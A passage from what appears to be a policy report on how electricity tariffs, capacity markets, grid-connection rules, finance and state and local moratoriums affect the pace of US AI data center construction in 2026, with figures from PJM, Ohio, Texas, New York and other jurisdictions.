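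The queue shrank in two steps, each of which removed 57% of the capacity that had reached it. Developers first had to pay a non-refundable fee for an engineering study to stay in the queue. Slides by the parent company, AEP (2025), show that by September 2025 they had paid it for projects totaling 13.0 GW. Developers then signed contracts, which covered 5,642 MW by February 2026, most of it in central Ohio, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

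AEP Ohio and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association both think that most of the lost demand was never real, though they disagree about the utility's motives. AEP Ohio says that the tariff filtered out "tire kickers". The association, whose members also pay for the grid, says that much of the 30 GW never existed. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports the association's view that the utility had inflated the figure from the beginning. The association also considers the later 13 GW forecast at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*, and it is challenging the tariff before the Ohio Supreme Court.

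The tariff's design supports them. A data center that expects to run near its contracted load loses almost nothing from an 85% minimum, since it would have bought that much power anyway. The minimum seriously threatens only developers without a tenant. A study fee is trivial next to a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, so the 17 GW that dropped out at that step can hardly have been close to construction. The 7.4 GW that left between study and contract is harder to judge. Some of those developers may have found the terms too risky, and others may have chosen another utility or decided to generate their own power.

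The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff encourages data centers to leave the grid. The institute, a free-market think tank, says connecting to AEP's grid can take four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine can be running in 12 to 18 months. On those figures, the wait is a much stronger reason to leave the grid than the tariff, and it predates the tariff.

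AEP Ohio still expects about 18 GW of data center demand by 2035, including contracts signed before the tariff, according to WOWO, an Indiana radio station. The combined peak demand of all the utility's customers was 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. After the tariff took effect, the Trump administration announced a 10 GW data center at Piketon in southern Ohio. WYSU (2026) reports that AEP counts it among the projects behind a $78 billion investment plan.

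Ohio's queue shrank by 24 GW, but there is little sign that the state lost much computing. Counting that reduction as canceled data centers would greatly overestimate the effect of large-load tariffs. The tariffs could even help serious developers, who no longer have to wait behind projects that nobody intends to build.

### Who pays for capacity in PJM

Inflated requests also cost customers money. PJM runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, including AEP Ohio's territory. Besides buying electricity, it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. It sets the price for this capacity in auctions based on forecasts of future demand, and customers throughout the region share the cost. The price jumps when the forecast rises faster than companies can build power plants.

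The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the 2028/2029 capacity auction, or 38%, to data center demand. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of all capacity charges. Data center demand in PJM's peak forecast grew from 7.9 GW to 21.5 GW over those auctions.

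Much of this demand did not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and $6.2 billion of that came from sites not yet built, so households were paying for forecast demand. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel doubts such forecasts because it calculated that the 32 GW of new load utilities expected by 2028 would need about $1 trillion of investment within PJM alone. Better screening of requests, as in Ohio, could therefore lower other customers' bills without stopping any data centers.

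Capacity is only part of the increase in electricity prices. In the first half of 2026, the total cost of wholesale power in PJM was $114.50 per MWh, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics estimates that it would have been $103.40 without the effect of data centers on capacity prices. The difference of $11.11 is 29% of the increase. The energy component rose by $23.47, with a severe spike in January. The $11.11 estimate excludes any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026), so their full share is probably higher.

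The same price increase that caused a political crisis for electricity customers hardly affects the data centers. PJM's capacity price rose elevenfold in a few years, from $28.92 to $325 per megawatt per day, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. For a 1 GW site, that adds $108 million a year, or 1.3% of its total cost.

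Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, so that data centers pay for it instead of other customers. If they had to cover the whole $6.3 billion, they would pay about $290 million per forecast gigawatt, or 3.5% of a site's yearly cost. They already pay part of this through their own bills, so the increase would be smaller, and they could easily afford it.

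A separate auction could slow construction in another way, though. Data centers would bid against one another for capacity from the few new power plants on offer, which could push the price far above today's. If PJM also refused to serve data centers that failed to buy capacity, the auction would effectively cap the number of data centers.

### The cost and supply of capital

Builders need most of their money before a site earns anything, so they depend on investors and lenders more than on any utility. Interest rates affect costs less than this dependence suggests, because AI chips last only about four years and most of their cost over that time is the purchase price. Raising the cost of capital from 6% to 9% adds 7% to the yearly cost of chips, compared with 20% for a building that lasts 15 years. Each percentage point adds about $200 million a year to the cost of a 1 GW site, as much as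 a 30% increase in its electricity price.

A shortage of capital threatens builders more than expensive capital does. A company that can't borrow at a reasonable rate has to stop building when its own cash runs out, and even some of the largest builders now spend more than they earn. *数据中心建设预期放缓，是美AI科技股崩盘主要原因吗？* (商业侦探社, 2026), a machine-written Chinese column, gives figures for the third quarter of 2026 that it attributes to the newspaper Economic Information Daily. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $9.1 billion, compared with plus $24.6 billion a year earlier. Meta's was minus $1.2 billion, Amazon's was minus $42 billion over 12 months, and only Microsoft's stayed positive.

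These companies have profitable businesses and can borrow easily. Oracle and specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave rely much more on debt. The economist Baker (2026) notes in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* that Oracle's longest bonds yielded more than 8.7% in early November, a rate typical of risky borrowers.

### The market fall of November 2026

In the American midterm elections on November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of Congress and several governorships, some of them with candidates who wanted to pause data center construction. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The stock market rose the next day, but Vistra, which sells electricity, fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13%, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

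The fall spread on November 5, when the Nasdaq lost 5.5% and the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, erasing nearly $3 trillion (Stevenson, 2026, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*). Nvidia fell 9%, and a fund that tracks chip companies fell more than 12%. Stocks partly recovered the next day after a strong jobs report (Barrett, 2026, *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash*).

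In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that President Trump was rewriting history when he blamed the voters, because investors had already realized that the industry was building too much. In mid-October, the research firm Gartner estimated that companies would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% the following week, well before anyone had voted.

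Share prices give some support to both sides, because different companies fell at different times. CoreWeave fell 15% in election week and ended it down 57% from a year earlier, so it had already lost about half its value before the week began. Oracle had lost 46% before falling 11% that week. For these indebted companies, the election added to an existing decline. The chip makers' losses were new, since Nvidia began the week about 9% above its level of a year earlier, and Micron, which makes memory chips, had more than tripled before losing 22% in days.

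That pattern fits investors who had long worried about debt and suddenly expected fewer data centers. Other news may have contributed, including weak earnings at some technology companies and heavy selling in Asia overnight. The day's delay also makes the election's role uncertain, since investors knew the main results on November 4 and bought shares anyway.

Shares in the companies that own most AI computing mostly rose over the week: Amazon gained 7.9%, Alphabet 2.1% and Microsoft 1.7%, while Meta fell 0.8%. Baker suggests that investors may have welcomed limits on construction, because these companies were borrowing huge sums for data centers that might never pay off. If so, a financial shock mainly changes which companies build data centers, since weaker companies cancel or sell their projects and richer ones can take over the sites and chips.

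The largest companies also showed some signs of pulling back. Microsoft canceled a deal to rent computing from Oracle, two weeks after withdrawing from a large British project, citing power supply problems there. Baker doubts that explanation and thinks Microsoft no longer needed the capacity. Two cancellations are too few to show that total construction slowed, especially since another company can rent what Microsoft gave up.

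AI developers also raise money by selling shares, and lower valuations make that more expensive. MacCarthy and Klaus report that Anthropic lowered the valuation it sought for its stock market listing from $2 trillion to between $1.3 and $1.5 trillion. To raise $100 billion, a company has to sell about 7% of itself at a $1.4 trillion valuation, compared with 5% at $2 trillion. Its owners will dislike selling the larger share, but the company can still raise the money.

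### Using finance on purpose

A central bank could slow AI construction by raising interest rates, but higher rates would hurt home buyers and small firms much more than Amazon. Bank regulators could be more selective by requiring banks to hold more capital against data center loans, or by limiting how much banks lend to heavily indebted builders. China did something similar to property developers in 2020, when it restricted borrowing by companies that exceeded set debt ratios. Several of the largest developers later defaulted, and construction fell sharply.

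AI builders would be harder to constrain this way than property developers, who relied on debt. The biggest AI companies can pay for most of their construction from income, and private funds and foreign governments could replace some of the bank loans. A lending rule would work best against specialist cloud companies, but their market share would probably pass to the five companies that already own most AI compute. A regulator worried about bad loans might accept that, but it would do little to reduce total computing.

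Investors' expectations of what governments will do also affect the cost of capital. A lender who thinks a state may ban data centers will ask for a higher rate before any ban exists. This effect takes only days and needs no new law, but it can fade just as quickly. CoreWeave's shares rebounded the week after the fall. A threat of restrictions keeps costs high only if investors believe governments will carry it out.

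## Limiting access to electricity

Limiting grid connections could slow data center construction much more than taxing electricity. AI companies can easily afford higher electricity prices, but they can't buy a grid connection quickly, and a year's delay costs a data center's owner more than a doubling of its electricity price. A limit would have this effect only while power is scarce and companies can't generate enough of their own.

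### How a data center gets connected

A developer usually applies to the local utility, which owns the power lines in the area. The project then goes through five steps:

| Step | What happens | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer asks for an amount of power at a certain place and date, and pays a fee | Demand proof of land and finance, or refuse sites in crowded areas |
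| Grid study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new load and look for overloaded lines | Set deadlines and decide which projects go first |
| Upgrades | The utility orders equipment and builds lines and substations | Decide who pays, and approve or reject new lines |
| Contract | The developer commits to buying a certain amount of power | Require new generation, or cuts in use at peak times |
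| Connection | The site starts drawing power, often in stages over several years | Cap what the site draws, or disconnect it in an emergency |

American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory, so regulators attach conditions to service more often than they refuse it. PJM's market monitor filed a complaint to establish that PJM could reject large loads, but federal regulators denied the complaint, RTO Insider reports.

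The rules for large customers are often vague. In the region run by the grid operator PJM, a utility can add a data center by notifying PJM and amending its service agreement, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which issued the order and oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, thinks PJM's rules may be unreasonable because they lack a clear application and study process for large loads.

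The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from North Dakota to Oklahoma, has written such a process. Most sites of 50 MW or more pay a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if engineers need to simulate very fast electrical disturbances. Like Ohio's study fee, these charges deter only speculative applicants. SPP gets more control from its operating conditions, which require each site to send live data, change its power use by no more than 20 MW a minute, and let the grid operator disconnect it remotely.

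Grid upgrades can take years even when nobody is trying to slow them down. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later say they can't deliver it until 2029. The utilities often pay no penalty.

Some conditions on grid access speed up construction. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a large data center in PJM would normally have to wait for every necessary grid upgrade, but a new interruptible service lets it connect earlier if it accepts power cuts when the grid is full. SPP offers a similar service for up to seven years. Requiring data centers to be interruptible may therefore protect other customers and still let companies build faster.

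### Is power the binding constraint?

CSIS and many developers and utilities consider power the main bottleneck. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median new power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. In late 2025, two finished data centers of about 48 MW each stood empty in Santa Clara, California, while the city's utility upgraded its grid. PJM's capacity auction for 2027/2028 left the region about 6.5 GW short of its reliability target.

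Some growth figures make the shortage look worse than it is. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that data center demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. But data centers used only 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to an estimate that CSIS cites, so 19% growth would have added just 0.8% to national demand. If their share has since doubled, the same growth adds 1.7%, which nearly matches the growth of the grid, and the grid also has to supply new factories and electric cars.

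Forecast shortages can also shrink quickly. PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new power supply. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, and the purchase may now be as small as 630 MW, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because AI companies can pay for alternatives to an ordinary grid connection. Their argument holds only if companies can afford these alternatives and get enough power from them in time.

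Companies can clearly afford on-site generators, because electricity is only about 8% of a site's yearly cost. It is less clear whether enough generators will arrive in time. SemiAnalysis expected American data center capacity to grow by 21 GW in 2026, and roughly 3 GW of capacity to run on on-site power by the end of that year. Even if all of that 3 GW were new, the grid would have supplied about six sevenths of the growth. So companies kept building in 2026 mostly because they could still get grid power.

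Estimates of how much data center capacity companies have built vary widely. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), citing the research firm Sightline Climate, reports that as many as half of the world's data center projects planned for 2026 could be late, and that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reply in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that most of the missing projects were never realistic. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction in the United States, while SemiAnalysis counts more than that for the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that developers build for tenants.

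SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, expects 14 to 16 GW instead of 21 GW. The lower figure matches the 14 GW increase in grid demand from American data centers in 451 Research's numbers. Both SynMax and SemiAnalysis sell their forecasts, so each has a reason to call the other side careless. Even 14 GW would be growth of more than a fifth in a year, so the industry doesn't appear to have run out of power.

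Global data from Epoch AI don't show a clear slowdown either, but they count all chips sold, including any that sit in a warehouse for lack of power. They would therefore not show the problem that CSIS describes.

Epoch AI has been right so far, but 2027 and 2028 will be a harder test. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the United States adds barely 15 GW of reliable generating capacity a year for all customers, and that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027. They expect on-site power to supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. If it does, limiting access to the grid will have much less effect than the shortage of grid power suggests. If turbines, pipelines or permits arrive late, power will become the binding constraint.

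Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, starts from a forecast that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At that pace, they would reach 500 GW by 2035, more than all the electricity Americans now buy. The 2025 figure is probably too low, since chip sales suggest about 22 GW, but a higher starting point would only make the problem arrive sooner. Trends like this usually stop before they reach such numbers, and limited power is one of the likelier reasons this one would.

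### Limits in Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway

Ireland has restricted data centers' grid connections for longer than most countries. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to assess new data centers by their location, ability to generate their own power and willingness to cut use on request. EirGrid, the national grid operator, indicated that it was unlikely to approve new connections around Dublin before 2028.

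Data centers with existing contracts kept growing. Their electricity use rose by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, and their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In absolute terms, the increase in 2024 was about half that in 2022. The limit probably contributed to this slowdown, but its effect took two or three years to appear.

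In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. A new data center has to provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its full demand. After a transition period of up to six years, it also has to cover 80% of its annual use with new renewable power from Ireland. The largest companies can meet both conditions, so the new policy will probably limit growth less than the old one, but it does more for the climate and grid reliability.

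The Dutch grid is so full that about 12,000 businesses, most of them unrelated to AI, were waiting for a new or larger connection in mid-2025. Since October 2024, grid operators have been able to give priority to projects that relieve congestion or serve a public need, such as hospitals. Companies that can't get an ordinary connection can sign a contract that guarantees power for only 85% of the hours in a year. A data center with batteries or generators can accept that more easily than a bakery can, so general grid congestion may hurt small businesses more than AI companies.

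In June 2025, Norway's government announced plans to temporarily ban new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most energy-intensive methods. Such a ban could free up electricity for AI.

### Texas

By April 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the requested power. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of the data center demand as phantom, but the remaining 46 GW or so is still more than half the state's record.

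Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to separate serious projects from speculative ones. Developers have to document their rights to the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree to cut their electricity use in emergencies. Speculative applications slowed after the law passed, but as in Ohio, that is little evidence of how many data centers companies will build.

The law also lets state regulators approve, reject or attach conditions to a data center's plan to take power directly from a plant that was operating before September 2025. This matters for large deals such as Amazon's plan for a 1,200 MW data center next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. A data center that builds a new plant avoids this review.

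New ERCOT rules, in force since July 2026, cap how much power each large site may draw from the grid. A 1,000 MW data center can connect with a limit of 100 MW if it generates the other 900 MW itself. A data center without generators can connect if, until new lines are ready, ERCOT can reduce its use in real time, for example from 150 to 100 MW. Texas therefore limits a site's use of grid power without limiting its computing. Several developers are planning sites in Texas with more than 5 GW of their own generation, partly because permits for on-site gas are easier to get.

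### The new federal rules

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW, mainly to get data centers connected faster. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* lists the main ideas, including finishing studies within 60 days for customers who agree to cut their electricity use, and charging large customers the full cost of grid upgrades.

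Data centers could afford the upgrades. According to comments cited by FERC, about 10 GW of growth in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, led to about $12 billion of investment in transmission. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity.

Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. For PJM, it suggested a threshold of 50 MW. In the orders, FERC explains what it expects but doesn't set a single national standard, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). FERC wants to avoid disrupting existing agreements, so most projects already under way should be unaffected.

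PJM planned to let data centers that bring no new power supply connect if they agreed to be the first to lose power when the grid ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Anyone who wants such a condition may therefore be more likely to get it from state governments.

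On November 16, grid operators sent FERC new proposals for connecting large loads. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, while other operators focus on flexible loads, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals would mostly change the order and terms of connection rather than limit AI.

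### Ways around a grid limit

A company that can't get a grid connection can build its own power plant. At Holbrook and colleagues' figure of $5 billion per gigawatt, spread over 20 years at 6%, building the plant costs about $50 per MWh. Gas at $4 per million British thermal units adds $41 per MWh if the turbine converts a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. The total is $91 per MWh before maintenance, compared with $75 for average grid power.

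Many companies want a power plant only until the grid connection is ready. If the plant has to pay for itself in five years, its power costs about $176 per MWh. That adds around $890 million, or 10%, to the annual cost of a 1 GW site, though the owner can recover some of it by selling the equipment. Building the plant is still much cheaper than waiting, since a one-year delay costs about $5.4 billion per gigawatt in the Carnegie model.

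The main technologies differ in speed and pollution:

- Large gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, compared with about 18 months in the past. Small turbines and engines are quicker but usually less efficient. At an efficiency of one third, a 1 GW site emits about 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, and developers can install them faster than large turbines. AEP agreed in January 2026 to pay $2.65 billion for about 900 MW of them, or $2.9 billion per gigawatt before installation. At an efficiency of 50%, they would emit about 3.2 million tonnes a year, with very little local air pollution.
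- Batteries can carry a site through a few hours of peak demand. Four hours of storage for 1 GW would cost $800 million at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. They produce no power themselves, so they can't replace a grid connection.
- Flexible operation means cutting use when the grid is short. Stopping for 1% of the year leaves $8.5 billion worth of equipment and services idle for 88 hours, which costs about $85 million per gigawatt.

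Flexible operation is by far the cheapest option. SemiAnalysis thinks it could free up tens of gigawatts on the existing grid, but expects contracts and regulation to slow its adoption. It helps that AI companies have become more tolerant of interruptions. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to run 99% of the time, without backup generators.

Air permitting can also hinder on-site generation. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was to use two gas plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a stricter air permit, and the requested limits were 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

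The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline, which would carry enough gas for about 2.4 GW at 50% efficiency. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and FERC opened a full review after an attempt to get fast approval failed. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, while Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, an air permit and a pipeline will have delayed the project by about two years.

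A limit on electricity would therefore have to cover more than grid power. A regulator could cap a site's total power, including what it generates itself. Air permits would need to treat neighboring generators as one plant and cover temporary turbines from the first day, which Mississippi's rules did not do for xAI. Without such rules, a strict grid limit may leave the amount of AI computing almost unchanged while increasing its pollution.

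Regulators can apply grid rules to on-site power plants that stay connected to the grid. PJM's rules let some customers subtract the power they generate themselves from their demand when PJM calculates their transmission charges. FERC considers those rules unreasonable and has ordered changes, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). A site with no grid connection avoids PJM's rules. Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid.

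### Building power faster, and stopping

Governments can also speed up AI computing by making power easier to get. In June 2026 FERC approved a fast track in PJM for up to 10 power projects a year over two years. Each has to supply at least 250 MW and come online within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5 GW.

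If AI data centers used all 5 GW, that would be 5% of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky projects for the United States in 2030. At the world's current rate of growth, an extra 5% of compute means reaching any later level about three weeks sooner, and only if chips are available to use the power. Canceling the fast track would cause a delay of about the same length, which would not be noticeable for several years.

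Keeping old power plants open provides power sooner than building new ones. In 2023 analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of American coal plants to retire by 2035, but many owners have since postponed closures. CSIS points out that a utility that closes a coal plant has to replace it before it can offer new capacity to data centers. PJM counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity as reliable, so a return to the 2023 schedule would remove roughly 5 to 7 GW of reliable capacity a year. That is a third to nearly a half of the reliable capacity the country now adds each year, though some of those closures may already be in the forecast. Returning to that schedule would help the climate, but AI companies could outbid most other customers for the remaining power.

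A government that badly wanted more computing could go much further. Epoch AI considers a national AI project that uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The project could expand the sites at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 GW by taking power from nearby plants. This would require only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, so the supply of chips would limit the project before electricity did.

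## Pausing or banning data center construction

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers. A company can still build under a tax if it pays, but it can't get past a moratorium by paying or by bringing its own generators. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. These pauses have so far delayed only a small part of the capacity due by the end of 2027. They could matter more from 2028, because builders have not yet started most of the sites planned for that year.

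### How a moratorium works

Most state proposals set a size threshold so they stop large AI sites but not a hospital's server room. Maine's legislature chose 20 MW, and New York's governor chose 50 MW. A threshold gives developers a reason to build just below it. Unless the rule counts neighboring buildings together, they also have a reason to split a campus into smaller projects.

A government can pause only the permits it issues. A county can stop rezonings and building permits, while a state environmental agency can stop air and water permits. Projects that already hold their permits usually continue, because many moratoriums exempt them and courts in most states protect owners who have done substantial work under a valid permit.

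Pauses commonly last between six months and three years, according to the newsletter Debate Arguments. Some last until a particular event, such as the passage of a new law.

A pause delays a project only if the project needs one of the stopped permits before the pause ends. Suppose a county stops approving site plans for 12 months. A developer who needs approval in month 3 waits nine months, one who needs it in month 10 waits two, and one who needs it in month 14 is not delayed. If the dates when developers need approval are spread evenly over the pause, the affected projects wait six months on average, half the length of the pause. A backlog of applications can lengthen the wait, but developers can use the time to finish designs, order equipment and arrange loans.

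When a pause ends, officials can let it lapse, extend it, or replace it with permanent rules. North Tonawanda, New York, extended its pause, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post by the cooling equipment maker Iceotope. Aton finds that most local pauses exist to give officials time to write development standards. SemiAnalysis, in posts collected by the aggregator Pulse Augur, considers those later rules more important than the pauses because the rules stay in force after the pauses expire.

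### What the states have done

Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium in the spring of 2026. Its legislature voted to stop new data centers above 20 MW for about 18 months while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The bill would have made almost no difference to AI computing. Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese summary of SemiAnalysis's research, puts the capacity it affected at less than 5 MW. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council.

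New York became the first state with a moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order pauses for up to a year state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, and requires the state's environmental department to propose rules in the meantime. According to Data Center Watch, large projects totaling more than 12 GW, some of them not data centers, were waiting for grid connections in the state. If that queue is as speculative as AEP Ohio's, where 19% of the requested capacity reached a contract, only about 2 GW would reach one.

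Some New York lawmakers consider the order too weak. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that a bill with stricter rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul in early December. Environmental groups and many upstate residents want her to sign it, and if she does, the rules could outlast the pause.

Oregon first froze the use of state land for data centers. On October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits, until July 1, 2027.

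Texas matters far more to AI. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect it to add close to 30% of new American capacity in 2028 (*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect to the Texas grid and halted approvals of new connections until the audit was complete. On September 21 he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

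The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues those permits, which cover air pollution, including from on-site gas generators, and stormwater runoff from construction sites. Developers usually get around limits on grid connections by generating power on site with gas, so halting air permits as well closed that option, at least in theory.

The pause had large gaps. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reports that two watchdog groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. TCEQ's online system had been clearing some construction permits automatically until the agency suspended those permits, shut down the system and required builders to apply on paper. Larned (2026), in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*,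 found that TCEQ was still handling certifications of air emissions much as before. If so, the pause was weakest on air emissions, where it could have done the most to stop on-site power generation.

TCEQ resumed its normal reviews in mid-November, less than eight weeks after Abbott stopped them, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott's office had told the agency that the grid operator, ERCOT, had finished collecting information on how data centers affect communities. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but did not plan to report its full findings until December 10. Public Citizen objected that TCEQ was issuing permits before anyone outside government had seen the results.

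The pause may return. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature protects residents (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027. A freeze that began when she took office in January would last at least four months if it ran to the end of the session, and seven or eight if it ran until new laws took effect in late summer. Developers can use the weeks before she takes office to collect as many permits as possible.

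| Measure | What it stops | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | Permits for sites above 20 MW | About 18 months | Vetoed |
| New York order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Up to one year | In force |
| Oregon freeze | Use of state land, air and water-discharge permits | Until July 1, 2027 | In force |
| Texas environmental pause | Air and stormwater permits | Until ERCOT finished its review | Ended in November |

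### Local pauses and the November votes

Counts of local restrictions differ widely. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported that 100 or more localities had moratoriums in late July. Two weeks later, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count of more than 530 local laws by the news site Heatmap. Heatmap's total is higher partly because it includes laws that restrict data centers without pausing them. Even 530 is small compared with the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, though many of the places without such laws have no site that a developer would want.

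In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes how they varied. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned sites that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. The one result in the industry's favor was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

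These results are strong evidence that the public opposes data centers, but only weak evidence that bans reduce computing. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and a ban in Piqua leaves developers free to build in most of Ohio. A statewide pause would stop construction in the rest of the state too, and 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary one in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Barkin and colleagues note that both major candidates for governor of Ohio also supported a pause, so the next governor will be someone who backed one.

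### How much capacity the pauses have delayed

SemiAnalysis has checked individual projects against local rules. In September it found that about 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with restrictions, but it expected delays to only 1.5 GW. By October, about 21 GW was in restricted areas and 2.3 GW, from three projects, was likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to come online in 2027.

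Most of the moratoriums did not cover the sites of planned projects, did not apply to the permits those projects needed, or would end before the projects needed them. Some projects inside a restricted area also had legal protection.

If all 2.3 GW were due in 2027 and slipped into 2028, the United States would lose 6% of its 2027 additions. At current growth rates, world compute would be about ten days behind schedule at the end of 2027. It would catch up once the three projects opened.

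The investment research firm Bernstein has a much higher figure. Live in the Future, a blog, reports that Bernstein considered 11% of a 338 GW global pipeline "stranded" in June 2026, or about 38 GW. That was up from about 26 GW a year earlier. (The 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027 is a separate number that happens to match.)

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks the dollar value of American data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its first report, in 2025, found $18 billion blocked and another $46 billion delayed over about a year. For the second quarter of 2025 alone, Data Center Watch put the combined total at $98 billion.

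| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | US capacity in areas with local moratoriums, leaving out the Texas permit pause | 2.3 of 21 GW likely delayed |
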